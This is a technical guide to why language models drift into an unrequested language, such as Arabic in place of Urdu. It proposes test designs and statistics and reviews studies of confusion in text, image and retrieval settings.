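1. Find the first wrong token. Save the exact prompt and settings, let a detector find the approximate place, and have someone who reads both languages mark the word. The switch can occur inside a word, as in a Spanish answer where the end of *epígrafes* ("headings") came out in Chinese. Some tokens are only part of a character, so *TLPO* generates three more tokens before checking the language. Urdu and Arabic also share words. "Ramadan" is spelled the same in both, so an answer that begins with it may already be heading into Arabic before the first clearly Arabic word. It helps to mark the last clearly Urdu word as well.

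2. Resample from that point. Keep the text before the wrong token and generate the rest 50 times with the original settings. If 10 of the 50 continuations start in Arabic, the rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 33%. Then run the whole prompt again 50 times to see whether other answers drift, and where.

3. Lower the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. The model divides each token's score, z, by the temperature, T, before converting the scores into probabilities:

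   P(token) = exp(z / T) / Σ exp(z / T)

Marchisio and colleagues illustrate this with the words "the quick brown". At a temperature of 1, the Chinese word for "fox" is in the nucleus with a 16.2% chance, and at 0.5 it drops out. Lowering the temperature can also be a remedy, but here it is a way to test whether chance caused the switch. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the top candidate, so if it still writes Arabic, random sampling isn't the cause.

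4. Inspect the probabilities. List the 20 most probable tokens at the confusion point and at the few positions before it, and add up the probabilities for each language. Check whether the software reports them before or after applying the temperature and cut-offs. Then put the right word in place of the wrong one and let the model continue. If it stays in Urdu, the problem was local. If it soon returns to Arabic, something in the prompt or the model keeps favouring Arabic.

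The results usually resemble one of these patterns, though a single answer can't prove the cause.

| What the tester finds | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| An Urdu word is most probable, and the drift disappears at a temperature of 0 | An unlucky draw | How often it happens with the product's real settings |
| An Arabic word is most probable in the middle of an Urdu answer | The preceding text or a bias towards certain tokens | Whether rewording the last Urdu sentence changes the result |
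| The first word is Arabic in nearly every run, even at a temperature of 0 | The prompt or the training leads the model to answer in Arabic | Whether the language changes when one part of the prompt does |
| The first word is sometimes Urdu and sometimes Arabic | Competing cues in the prompt | Which cue shifts the balance |

For the third and fourth patterns, the tester can change the prompt instead of examining more tokens, for example by asking for the same meal plan without mentioning Ramadan.

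## Testing whether a cultural or religious association caused the switch

If the user in Lahore asks for the same meal plan without mentioning Ramadan and gets an answer in Urdu, the religious association still may not have caused the earlier switch to Arabic. The two answers could differ by chance. Removing the mention of Ramadan also removes words that Urdu and Arabic share, and a possible hint that the user is an Arab. A tester has to define the religious association precisely enough to tell it apart from these other explanations.

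### The hypothesis and its rivals

The religious hypothesis is that an Islamic topic makes an Arabic answer more likely even when the instruction, the target language and the rest of the request stay the same:

effect = P(Arabic answer | Urdu requested, Islamic topic) − P(Arabic answer | Urdu requested, matching secular topic)

If the hypothesis is right, the effect is above zero, and the extra drift is mainly into Arabic rather than English or Hindi. The cultural version of the test replaces the Islamic topic with a secular one tied to Arab countries, such as renting a flat in Cairo.

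The table shows what these two hypotheses and their rivals predict for English prompts that ask for an Urdu answer.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Religious association | More Arabic on Islamic topics than on matching secular ones |
| Cultural association | More Arabic on topics with an Arab setting, religious or not |
| Shared script | Arabic on any topic, but rarely if the target language uses the Latin alphabet |
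| Shared vocabulary | More Arabic wherever the answer needs many words that Urdu took from Arabic |
| Descent | Hindi or Punjabi, not Arabic |
| Amount of training data | Mostly English, then other large languages, on any topic |
| Guess about the user's native language | Arabic when details suggest an Arab user, whatever the topic |

Shared vocabulary is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Urdu answers about Ramadan contain many words that also exist in Arabic, so an Islamic topic could increase drift even if the model did not associate Islam with Arabic. Non-religious legal topics help separate the two explanations, because Urdu also took legal words such as *qanoon* (law) and *wakeel* (lawyer) from Arabic.

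A model might switch from Urdu to Arabic because it saw more Arabic in training overall, rather than because of a religious association. Arabic made up 1.66% of the training data of mT5, an older multilingual Google model, and Urdu 0.61%, according to figures in Chen and colleagues. A general advantage like this should favour Arabic on every topic. But training data could also create a religious association, for example if the model saw far more text about Ramadan in Arabic than in Urdu.

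A shared script can cause a switch that an observer might mistakenly blame on the religious subject. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026) describes a question-answering system for Islamic topics. The system's greeting tool classifies a message as Arabic if more than 30% of its characters come from the Unicode blocks for Arabic letters. Urdu letters are in those blocks too, so this rule would probably cause the system to answer an Urdu greeting in Arabic.

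The closest thing to direct evidence for a cultural association is still the Punjabi dialogue in DeepSeek's Urdu stories, but there were no control stories without the Pakistani setting. One story was titled "Evening in Swat", after a valley in northern Pakistan where most people speak Pashto. A model that linked each place with its local language would be expected to switch to Pashto in that story, but Adeeba and colleagues describe switches only into Punjabi. That fits a general link between Pakistan and Punjabi, but the shared descent of Urdu and Punjabi would predict the same switches.

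### English prompts with Russian answers

In the most thorough investigation of an unexpected switch, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered some English prompts in other languages. They used a new tool, the natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal state into text.

The tool consists of two language models. The first receives the internal state at one token, a long list of numbers h, and writes a short description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training makes the reconstruction error as small as possible:

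error = average of ‖h − reconstruction from the description of h‖²

A description that captures more of the internal state should allow a better reconstruction. The finished tools accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the numbers.

The procedure doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and many contain invented details, which the researchers call confabulations. In one example from Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the tool described a text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't there. False claims stayed about equally common throughout training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were also more reliable. The researchers could check claims about the text in front of the model, but they had no comparable way to check claims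 about its reasoning.

In the Russian case, the user's prompt was in English and mentioned vodka. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. The mention of vodka does not seem to have caused this inference, because "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before the prompt reached the word "vodka". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

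They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched, one each into Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted mentions of languages in the descriptions. In all five, the destination language appeared consistently, well before the model started writing in it. Other foreign languages hardly appeared.

Because the signs of a foreign language appeared before any plausible cue, the researchers suspected an error in the training data. Someone might have translated foreign prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to answer some English prompts in Russian, using traces of Russian in the prompt to identify which ones. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

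The explanation is convincing, mostly because two pieces of evidence, the champagne test and the training data, don't depend on the descriptions being true. The language counts are also the kind of repeated, general claim that the tool tends to get right. The last step is the weak point. Anthropic's summary describes the data as the cause of the switches, while the paper says only that finding the data corroborated the hypothesis. Retraining the model without the faulty pairs would test this directly.

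The champagne test shows that the model could produce this answer without the word "vodka", but the rest of the prompt may have contained other hints of Russian. A model that has learned to use such hints could well rely on food, names or religious practices. A mention of Ramadan would then make an Arabic answer more likely by changing the model's guess about the user.

The prompts also didn't specify a language for the answer. Oh and colleagues distinguish between breaking an explicit language instruction and misjudging the language when the user never named one. The Claude cases are of the second kind, so they don't show that a guess about the user's first language can override an instruction like "answer in Urdu".

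### Recognising a culture without acting on it

Other models rely much less on the user's first language. Before their extra training, for example, the two small models that Jang and colleagues tested mostly followed the language of the latest question.

A model can also recognise a user's culture and then fail to use it in its answer. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) created 4,992 short conversations with users from ten countries. Each contained up to two hints about the user's country, such as a French phone number or a purchase from the French shop Fnac. The models then had to estimate something in a picture, often a temperature, distance or price, in a unit that suited the user. For example, a French user should get an oven temperature in Celsius, and an American user should get it in Fahrenheit.

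The best model from each of four families named the right country about 80% of the time with one hint and almost always with two. Their choice of units improved much more slowly, even though the prompt asked them to answer in line with the user's cultural background. Telling the models to work out the background before answering largely closed the gap in the stronger ones.

The study is only indirect evidence about language drift because it tested units rather than languages. Still, it means a tester can't ask a model which culture a prompt suggests and treat the reply as evidence about drift. It also suggests that cultural cues may have more influence when a model reasons before answering, so a drift test should use the same reasoning setting as the product.

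### Similar languages

If associations between languages cause drift, models should confuse similar languages more often than dissimilar ones. Chen and colleagues compared eight models' results on the Language Confusion Benchmark with several measures of language similarity. For each language, they turned its confusion scores with the other languages into shares that add up to 1 (P), did the same with its similarity scores (Q), and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

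KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

A divergence of 0 means that the two patterns are identical. The table gives averages over languages and settings.

| Basis of the similarity measure | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Words with the same range of meanings, from WordNet | 0.149 |
| Sounds used in the languages | 0.165 |
| Words with the same range of meanings, from CLICS | 0.167 |
| Structural features, from the WALS database | 0.195 |
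| Grammar, from the Grambank database | 0.265 |
| Basic word lists, better of two versions | 0.586 |
| Descent | 12.831 |

The measures based on meaning compare which ideas languages express with a single word. Russian *ruka*, for instance, can mean either "hand" or "arm", and languages that combine the same meanings count as similar. Chen and colleagues conclude that this kind of similarity corresponds most closely to confusion and that shared descent is a poor predictor of it.

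The first conclusion is based on small differences. Similarity in sound matches the pattern of confusion almost as well as similarity in meaning, which is odd for models that process only text. This may be because any measure that spreads similarity evenly across languages has low divergence when the confusion is also spread evenly. Including a dummy measure that treats all languages as equally similar would help test this.

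The huge figure for descent is probably an artefact. Unrelated languages have a similarity of zero, and the program adds 10⁻¹⁰ to avoid dividing by zero. One unrelated language with 10% of the confusion therefore adds 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 10⁻¹⁰), or 2.07, to the divergence, which is 14 times the total for the best measure. Descent may still be a poor guide, but we can't tell how poor it is from this comparison.

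Even a perfect match would only be a correlation. Languages that divide up meanings the same way have often influenced each other for centuries, so they may also share a region, a religion and many loanwords. The benchmark doesn't include Urdu or Persian, and nobody varied the topic while keeping everything else the same.

Chen and colleagues also analysed an experiment in which researchers controlled which languages the models were trained on. The task was to reconstruct a text from its embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Models trained on two languages that shared a script or family produced more confusion than models trained on two languages that shared neither. This is better evidence that relatedness matters, but reconstructing a text is very different from answering a question, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of script from that of family.

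Two other findings suggest that similarity between languages can't be the main explanation. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* found that models differed considerably in which language pairs they confused. Similarity between two languages doesn't depend on the model, so it can't explain those differences. The paper also found a correlation of 0.63 between the amount of confusion when a language was the source and the amount when it was the target. Some languages therefore seem prone to confusion whatever language they are paired with.

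The second finding comes from models that went through unlearning in English. Qwen2 drifted into Chinese, while Llama 3.1 drifted into Spanish. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* compared the models' internal representations and found that the closest language to English was Chinese in Qwen2 and Spanish in Llama 3.1. Chinese has no close tie to English by descent, script or region, so two languages can be close inside a model without being related in any ordinary sense. The paper treats this closeness as the cause of the drift, but its evidence comes from only two models, and the amount of Chinese and Spanish in their training data could explain both the closeness and the drift.

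### Drift into larger relatives

Drift between related languages most often replaces a small language with a larger relative, as when a model answers in Hindi instead of Bhojpuri. These cases are the least useful for testing the cultural hypothesis, because nearly all the possible causes would lead the model to the same larger language.

In *INDICGENBENCH*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had native speakers review summaries and translations by Google's PaLM-2-L, with 20 examples of each task per language. In Awadhi, Haryanvi and Chhattisgarhi, which are related to Hindi and share its script, the model mixed in Hindi words and put the wrong endings on main verbs. The reviewers also read Konkani, which uses the same script but is less close to Hindi, and the paper doesn't list Hindi mixing among the problems there. That may mean a shared script isn't enough to cause mixing, but the sample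 is tiny and the paper gives no error counts.

The same study hints at a different cause. Each summarising prompt included one worked example, and the language of that example strongly affected the scores. The table shows PaLM-2-L's scores, which measure how many character sequences a summary shares with a human-written reference.

| Language of the example | Nine better-resourced Indian languages | Thirteen low-resource languages |
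|---|---|---|
| The target language | 25.2 | 17.5 |
| Hindi | 4.7 | 13.8 |
| English | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A score below 1 is hard to explain unless the model wrote most of its summaries in English, the language of the example. When the example was in Hindi, the model may have written many of them in Hindi. Those summaries would score badly against a Tamil reference but fairly well against an Awadhi one, because Awadhi shares Hindi's script and many of its words. If so, the answer's language depended on the example's language, and the drift was largely invisible in the scores for the languages closest to Hindi.

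Moroccan Arabic, or Darija, has a similar relationship with Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language that Arabs learn at school. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on Darija and seven other Arabic dialects. It scored answers by multiplying the probability that an answer was in dialect by the probability that it came from the right country. When English prompts asked for a dialect, only GPT-4o scored above 13%, and only for half the dialects. Most of the failed answers were in Standard Arabic. One of the researchers had to write in Egyptian Arabic for 14 turns before ChatGPT replied in it.

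Standard Arabic has ties to Darija by descent, script, region, culture and religion, so a switch to Standard Arabic isn't enough to show which of these matters. Comparing the same model before and after instruction tuning is more informative. Cohere's Command models kept to the user's dialect better before tuning than after it. The researchers suspect that the tuning data was mostly Standard Arabic and formal text. Llama 3.1 did about equally well before and after tuning, so this doesn't happen to every model.

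Training can also push a model in the opposite direction. *Atlas-Chat* (2024) describes a model tuned on Darija that understood an English instruction but answered in Darija. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026), R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues had a version of the model translate Darija into English. In at most five of the 100 translations they examined, it answered in Arabic or repeated the Darija. These errors were rare, but the model was drifting away from English, the language with by far the most training data overall. The drift seems to depend on which language dominated the most recent training.

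The evidence on Chinese languages is less clear. In *SINITICMTERROR*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2025) had eight small open models translate ten English sentences into Cantonese. Only three could do it reliably, and two of those had documented Cantonese training data. The researchers checked for traditional characters and for characters specific to Cantonese, so some of the failed answers could have been Cantonese in simplified characters rather than Mandarin. Llama and the translation model NLLB-200 couldn't produce usable text in Wu, the group of varieties that includes Shanghainese.

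### Religious association

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of religion on the language of an answer. Research on Islamic questions has focused on whether the answers are correct. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025), for example, tested several models on religious questions in English and Arabic, measuring their accuracy and how often they declined to answer. It doesn't report whether the models answered in the language of the question.

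In its results, every model answered questions about Islam less accurately in Arabic than in English, although the questions were originally in Arabic. Better knowledge of Islam in Arabic is therefore an unlikely reason for those models to switch to Arabic.

### A test that could separate the explanations

The missing experiment is simple to run. A tester writes 200 requests in English, each with a blank for the topic and the same final instruction, "Answer in Urdu." The tester then fills each blank with several topics in turn, so the prompts made from one request differ only in topic. The table shows an example request.

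| Topic | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Secular | Plan a week of meals for exam season | The baseline |
| Islamic | Plan a week of meals for Ramadan | The religious hypothesis |
| Another religion | Plan a week of meals for Lent | Whether any religious topic has this effect |
| Arab setting | Plan a week of meals for exam season in Cairo | The cultural hypothesis |

To test whether shared vocabulary caused the switch, the tester needs a separate set of secular requests, such as questions about tenancy law, whose Urdu answers contain many Arabic loanwords. Readers should confirm that these answers contain about as many Arabic loanwords as the answers about Ramadan.

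The tester then repeats everything with Persian, Turkish and Indonesian as the target language. Like Urdu, all three have many Muslim speakers and many Arabic loanwords but are not related to Arabic by descent. Urdu and Persian use scripts derived from Arabic, while Turkish and Indonesian use the Latin alphabet. Comparing the Arabic answers across the four languages should help to separate the explanations.

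| Arabic answers are more common | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| On Islamic topics in all four languages | Religious association |
| On Islamic topics, but only in Urdu and Persian | Religious association or shared vocabulary that depends on the script |
| On all topics, but only in Urdu and Persian | Shared script |
| On Islamic and legal topics alike | Shared vocabulary |
| On topics set in Cairo, but not on Islamic ones | Cultural association or a guess about the user |

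Comparing topics within one language is more reliable than comparing languages, because Urdu and Turkish differ in much more than their alphabet. A better way to test the effect of the script is to also ask for "Urdu in Latin letters", which many people use in text messages. If the effect of Ramadan disappears, the script matters, but if it remains, the script can't be the whole explanation.

To test whether the drift comes from an inference about the user's first language, the tester can add this sentence to every prompt: "My first language is German, and this is for an Urdu-speaking neighbour." If it does, the drift should go into German or disappear. If the topic itself is responsible, prompts about Ramadan should still get answers in Arabic.

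The rules for scoring quotations and loanwords apply here too, and should also cover greetings and blessings. For example, *Fanar-Sadiq*'s greeting tool deliberately begins its replies to English speakers with an Arabic greeting in Latin letters. Two people should judge the flagged answers without seeing the prompts. The answers will often reveal the topic anyway, so the judges need clear written rules.

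Finally, the tester should choose one main comparison in advance, such as the rate of Arabic answers to Urdu requests about Ramadan versus exam season. Making three comparisons with the baseline in each of four languages gives twelve comparisons. If these were independent and no topic had any effect, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% level.

### Reading the result

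In this invented result, a model has answered each of the 200 Urdu requests once per topic.

| Topic | Arabic answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ramadan | 12 of 200 | 6% |
| Exam season | 2 of 200 | 1% |

The difference is five percentage points. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of answers, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

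= 0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94/200 + 0.01 × 0.99/200)

= 0.05 ± 0.036

The interval runs from 1.4 to 8.6 percentage points. The formula is rough when one count is as small as two, but a method based on Wilson intervals gives nearly the same range, from 1.4 to 9.3. Zero is outside both, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be anywhere from barely noticeable to almost one answer in ten. The formula also ignores that the prompts come in matching pairs. The tester can account for this by resampling whole pairs, as with repeated answers to one prompt.

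This result would show that changing the topic to Ramadan made this model answer in Arabic more often. Only the other conditions could show whether the cause was religion, vocabulary or the model's guess about the user.

The conclusion also depends on how a few answers are classified. If six of the 12 Arabic answers turn out to be Urdu answers with long quotations from the Quran, the count becomes six against two. The difference is then two percentage points, with an interval from −0.7 to 4.7, and chance is again a reasonable explanation.

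Comparisons between languages are even less certain. Suppose Turkish requests get five Arabic answers about Ramadan and two about exam season, a difference of 1.5 points with an interval from −1.1 to 4.1. Testing whether Ramadan has a different effect in Urdu than in Turkish requires comparing the two effects directly. They differ by 3.5 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 7.9, so they could well be the same size. Finding an effect in Urdu but not in Turkish therefore doesn't show that the script matters.

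The best current models may drift too rarely for a test of this size. In the translation test in *Language Confusion Gate*, stray Latin letters appeared in 0.35% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers, 0.50% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 1.06% of DeepSeek-V3.1's. Complete switches into Arabic could be even rarer. About 210 prompts per topic give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 6%, but detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300. It makes sense to find out which topics matter using a small open model that drifts often, then run only those comparisons on a larger model.

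## Checking what images and foreign-language documents do to the answer's language

Besides the user's own words, a prompt can contain images and documents, including web pages that an app adds without showing the user. The user in Lahore might upload a photo of a packet of dates with Arabic writing on it, then ask in English for recipes in Urdu. If the recipes come back in Arabic, the photo is a likely cause. Most of the published evidence, though, is about images and documents that make a model drift into English.

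### How a model takes in an image

A vision-language model (VLM) accepts images as well as text and answers in text. Many open VLMs copy the design of LLaVA, which joins two existing models. The first, a vision encoder, divides the image into small patches and computes a list of numbers, z, for each patch. A small network called a projector, f, converts each list into a new one, h, with the same length as the lists that represent tokens in the second model, an ordinary language model:

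h = f(z)

The language model then treats the converted patches as part of the prompt.

The language model never receives a caption in English or any other language, so a photo without writing should not affect the language of the answer.

LLaVA's language model could learn to answer in English when a prompt includes an image, because more than 99% of LLaVA's training examples are in English. The first of two training stages changes only the projector, which learns from 558,000 captioned images. In the second, the projector and the language model both learn from about 665,000 examples of instructions and answers, mostly about images.

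### What adding an image does

The first study of this problem was *Why do LLaVA Vision-Language Models Reply to Images in English?* by Hinck, Holtermann and colleagues (2024). They took 7,740 tasks in 14 languages from three sets of questions about images. Each model did every task twice, once with the image and once with a text description in its place. They used GlotLID to identify the language of the answers and labelled 1,000 answers by hand to correct for its errors.

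The table shows how far language fidelity fell when the model got the image instead of the description, in percentage points.

| Model | Smallest fall among the three sets | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 5.9 | 13.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 10.8 | 19.2 |
| LLaVA-Gemma 2B | 42.9 | 52.9 |

A fourth model, BakLLaVA, showed no significant fall on one of the sets. For the other models, the effect appeared on all three.

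These averages probably understate the problem for people who don't write in English. The tasks include 842 in English, where drift into English can't happen. Only 60 are in Urdu, and the results combine all the languages, so we can learn little about Urdu from them.

A text description in the question's language gives the model more text in that language, which could raise fidelity by itself. Part of the gap could therefore come from the missing description rather than from the image.

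### Which part of the model causes it

To find the cause, Hinck and colleagues trained 14 versions of the 7B model with different parts. They replaced its language model, Vicuna, which is mainly English, with one trained on Chinese and English or one trained further on German. They replaced the vision encoder, CLIP, which had learned from English captions, with DINOv2, which had learned from images alone. They also used software to translate the training examples into Chinese and German.

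| Change | Effect on Chinese fidelity with an image | Effect on German fidelity with an image |
|---|---|---|
| Language model better at the target language | +17 points | +7 points |
| Vision encoder trained without text | −20 points | −11 points |
| Training examples in the target language | −16 points | −37 points |

The last row is odd because training a model to discuss images in German should make it more likely to answer in German. The researchers suggest that the machine translations may have been too poor and that DINOv2 may not have worked well with these language models, but they did not test either idea.

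The first row is the basis for their conclusion that the language model is the main cause. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because of the formula behind the table:

fidelity = β₀ + image × (β₁ + β₂ × language model + β₃ × encoder + β₄ × training language) + error

"Image" is 1 if the prompt has an image and 0 if it doesn't. Without an image, the bracketed terms drop out, so the formula gives all versions the same fidelity on text alone. But a model trained on more Chinese may answer Chinese questions in Chinese more often with or without an image. The formula would wrongly count that general improvement as a smaller effect of the image.

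Inside the models, the converted image patches formed their own cluster, apart from the text of every language. The clusters had nearly the same structure in a version trained in Chinese and one trained in German. This suggests that the projector doesn't simply turn images into something close to English text, although the researchers caution that a visible gap between clusters doesn't prove how the model interprets them.

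Finally, they tried to correct the language while the model was writing. They took the sentence "Describe this image in detail." in English and in the target language, and recorded the internal state for each at a layer one-third of the way through the language model. They then subtracted one from the other:

direction = state for the target-language sentence − state for the English sentence

Adding this direction to the same layer for every new token recovered 5.5 points of fidelity for LLaVA-1.5 7B, 7.3 for the 13B version and about 17 each for BakLLaVA and LLaVA-Gemma. These gains are impressive for a method that needs one sentence per language and no training, although someone has to specify the target language.

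Hinck and colleagues say this confirms that the language model is responsible. However, a push towards German could produce more German whatever had caused the English. With the correction, BakLLaVA's fidelity was 9.8 points above its level without an image, so the method did more than cancel the image's effect.

### Adding multilingual text to the visual training

Visual training can undo even a strong language model's multilingual abilities. In *Breaking Language Barriers in Visual Language Models via Multilingual Textual Regularization*, Pikabea, Lacunza and colleagues (2025) built a visual language model on Salamandra, a language model trained in 35 European languages. After visual training in English only, the visual model wrote just 2.7% of its captions in German when the prompt was in German.

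The remedy was to mix 315,496 text-only examples into the visual training, roughly one for every 20 visual examples. Most were in English, but they covered 21 languages in all. The model still trained on German text, though none of it was paired with images. The table shows the percentage of captions that GlotLID identified as being in the prompt's language.

| Language | English visual training only | With multilingual text | With multilingual text and merging |
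|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2.7 | 88.7 | 94.1 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 92.9 | 96.4 |
| French | 12.2 | 85.7 | 95.5 |
| Dutch | 5.6 | 91.8 | 96.1 |
| Russian | 3.8 | 52.9 | 92.4 |

The improvement is far too large to come from detector errors, but GlotLID accepted some captions that contained English words. Pikabea and colleagues therefore also had a language model check that each caption was entirely in one language. By this stricter measure, fidelity still exceeded 65% in every case except Russian without merging.

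The text had to be in the right language. When the researchers left German out and kept the other European languages, German fidelity reached only 5.4%. With German included, it reached 88.7% when they spread the text over the last three of the four training stages, but 24.5% when they added it all in the final stage.

It's harder to tell how much text a model needs. Russian fidelity was 91.5% with a quarter of the text, 52.9% with the full amount, and 93.3% with twice the amount. The researchers trained only one model for each amount, so these differences may be due to chance in training. A developer who tries the method should check every language rather than rely on an average.

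The last column of the table adds a step called model merging. It combines each weight (an adjustable number inside the model) of the visually trained language model with the corresponding weight from before visual training:

merged weight = α × weight after visual training + (1 − α) × original weight

Merging restores some of the original model's command of languages but removes some of what the model learned about images. Accuracy on AI2D, a test of questions about diagrams, fell from 75.4% to 57.2%. Adding the text without merging had not lowered accuracy on this test. Other values of α and another way of combining the weights gave similar trade-offs.

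Merging also lowered the score for how closely the captions matched German ones written by people, from 20.4 to 16.1. The merged model wrote German 94% of the time, but it scored only slightly higher than the model with English-only visual training, which got 15.0 with nearly all its captions in the wrong language. For most products, adding text without merging looks like the better choice.

Both studies tested the prompt's language more than explicit instructions about which language to answer in, and neither tested whether a model answers in Arabic instead of Urdu or makes any similar switch. The comparison with text descriptions measures how an image affects a model that is already trained. The captions all came with an image, so they can't show whether English visual training also made the model answer text-only prompts in English.

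### English answers despite an instruction

Newer models sometimes answer in English even when the prompt asks for another language. Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) found this with Bengali in *Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens*. Their benchmark has 1,152 images of Bengali food, politics, sport and other subjects. The caption prompt asks for the chosen language "only" and forbids words from other languages. The researchers checked 200 answers by hand, 100 to Bengali prompts and 100 to English ones, and found notable errors in 94.

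Language violations made up 11 of the 94 errors (11.7%), but the rate per answer is more useful. Ten of the violations came from the 100 Bangla prompts, a rate of 10% (95% interval: 5.5% to 17.4%). The other came from an English prompt, which is puzzling because the researchers define the category as English text where the prompt required another language.

In one example, Gemma3-4B had to give the footballer Hamza Choudhury's position in Bangla. It answered in English with "batsman", a cricket role.

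Some failures in Urdu are unintelligible text rather than drift into another language. In *VLURes*, Atuhurra, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave VLMs images with long articles in English, Japanese, Swahili and Urdu. Qwen2-VL 7B did well on the English and Japanese material, but its responses to Swahili and Urdu were unintelligible. A tester should record such answers as unclear and not assign them a destination language.

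Where these image studies found drift, it was into English, not a culturally related language. The Bengali study could hardly have found a culturally related switch in its Bangla answers, because a photo of Bengali food would push the model towards Bangla, the language it was supposed to use. The English prompts are more informative, because if Bengali images tended to draw answers in Bangla, some of those 100 answers should have been in Bangla. There was at most one violation of any kind.

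A better test would be to ask for Hindi or Urdu captions of the same Bengali images, because the requested language would then not match the culture in the picture. Sayeedi and colleagues also ran their benchmark in Hindi and Urdu, but only answers to the Bangla and English prompts were checked by hand.

The images may not have caused the English words either. The instructions around the Bangla questions were in English, and one prompt type included an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bangla. Separating these causes would require a version of each prompt without the image.

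### Flags and landmarks

There is good evidence that cultural cues in an image can mislead a model about what the image shows. For *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, Irawan, Hanif and colleagues collected pictures of 243 dishes, garments and musical instruments from 57 countries. They pasted a small flag of another country into the top right corner of each picture, or a landmark into the bottom left, or both. The researchers then asked models to name the object and its country of origin.

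Adding cues such as flags and landmarks to images reduced accuracy in all 14 model settings, including those from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families. Flags reduced accuracy by up to 18.4% and landmarks by up to 6.9%. Cues that an image generator worked into the scene reduced accuracy by an average of 17.3%, about twice the 8.4% for pasted cues.

To see whether the cue caused the errors, the researchers calculated how often a wrong answer named the country of the added cue:

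distraction likelihood = P(country of the cue | wrong country)

This was higher for models that were generally worse at naming the country. In one picture of adobo, a Filipino dish, the model's attention (how strongly it draws on each part of the input) was mainly on a Brazilian flag. A Gemini model also mentioned flags in its written reasoning. When considering where a garment might come from, it leaned towards the Democratic Republic of the Congo because of the flag in the corner.

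The attention maps come from a Qwen model that the researchers chose partly because its errors tended to follow the cue, so the maps show how the mistake can happen but not how common it is. The accuracy figures are better evidence of that.

These findings concern recognition, not the language of the answer. A model that mistakes a Filipino dish for a Brazilian one may still describe it in perfect Urdu. Miao and colleagues' study of ovens and temperatures showed that a model can also infer a user's culture without using it in the answer. But Irawan and colleagues provide a ready-made way to test whether cultural cues affect language. A tester can add an Arab country's flag to a photo, ask for an answer in Urdu and count how many answers are in Arabic. Jordan's flag would be a better choice than Saudi Arabia's, which has Arabic writing on it.

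### Retrieved documents

Many apps search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages to the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Because so much of the available text is in English, the passages added to a Chinese question are often in English.

*Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested how the language of the passages affects the language of the answer by changing only the passages' language. It tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on three sets of 1,000 questions, translated into English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. The instructions, the question and four worked examples were in the target language, and the prompt explicitly asked for an answer in that language.

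When the passages were in Chinese, 92.0% of the answers to Chinese questions were in Chinese, compared with 68.4% when the passages were in English. Since everything else stayed the same, the language of the passages must have caused the difference.

The model's tendency to copy the language of what it has just read explains only some of the drift. Most drifted answers were in English even when the passages were in Arabic or Russian. An Arabic passage made a Chinese answer less likely, but the model then usually switched to English rather than Arabic. The pattern is similar for images, where unfamiliar input also makes these models fall back on English.

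This is some evidence that Arabic material in a prompt isn't enough to produce an Arabic answer, but it doesn't rule out that effect for Urdu. No two of the four languages share a script or close cultural ties the way Urdu and Arabic do, and the two models are small.

Worked examples improved the answers but also made the model answer in the wrong language more often. For Russian questions, they raised the average ROUGE score, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, from 0.193 to 0.373. The share of answers in Russian fell from 99.1% to 89.5%, even though the examples were also in Russian. The paper suggests that the examples encourage longer reasoning, which gives the model more chances to switch languages.

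In a sample of drifted answers, the main problem in about 55% to 74% was how the model wrote a name. An English spelling of a person's name in a Chinese answer is a smaller problem than a whole explanation in English, and some testers wouldn't count it as drift.

The paper argues that the models understood the passages and failed only in choosing the language. The test was to translate the drifted answers back into the target language and score them again. For Llama 3 on Chinese questions with English passages, this raised the ROUGE score from 0.182 to 0.263, which shows that the original score had penalised some good answers for their language. But GPT-4o judged only 54.7% of the answers in this setting to match the reference in meaning. Without the same figure for Chinese passages, we can't tell whether the English passages also made the content worse.

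The paper's remedy, which penalises wrong-language tokens during generation, needs no change to the documents.

### One sentence of Hindi

A single irrelevant sentence can change the language of an answer. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) asked five small models 500 English trivia questions. Before each question, they added one sentence in Hindi, telling the model that the sentence was unrelated to the question and asking the model to ignore it.

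| Model | Answers containing Devanagari | "I don't know" without the sentence | "I don't know" with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2% | 6.6% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2% | 7.2% | 10.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 1.0% | 8.2% | 24.8% |
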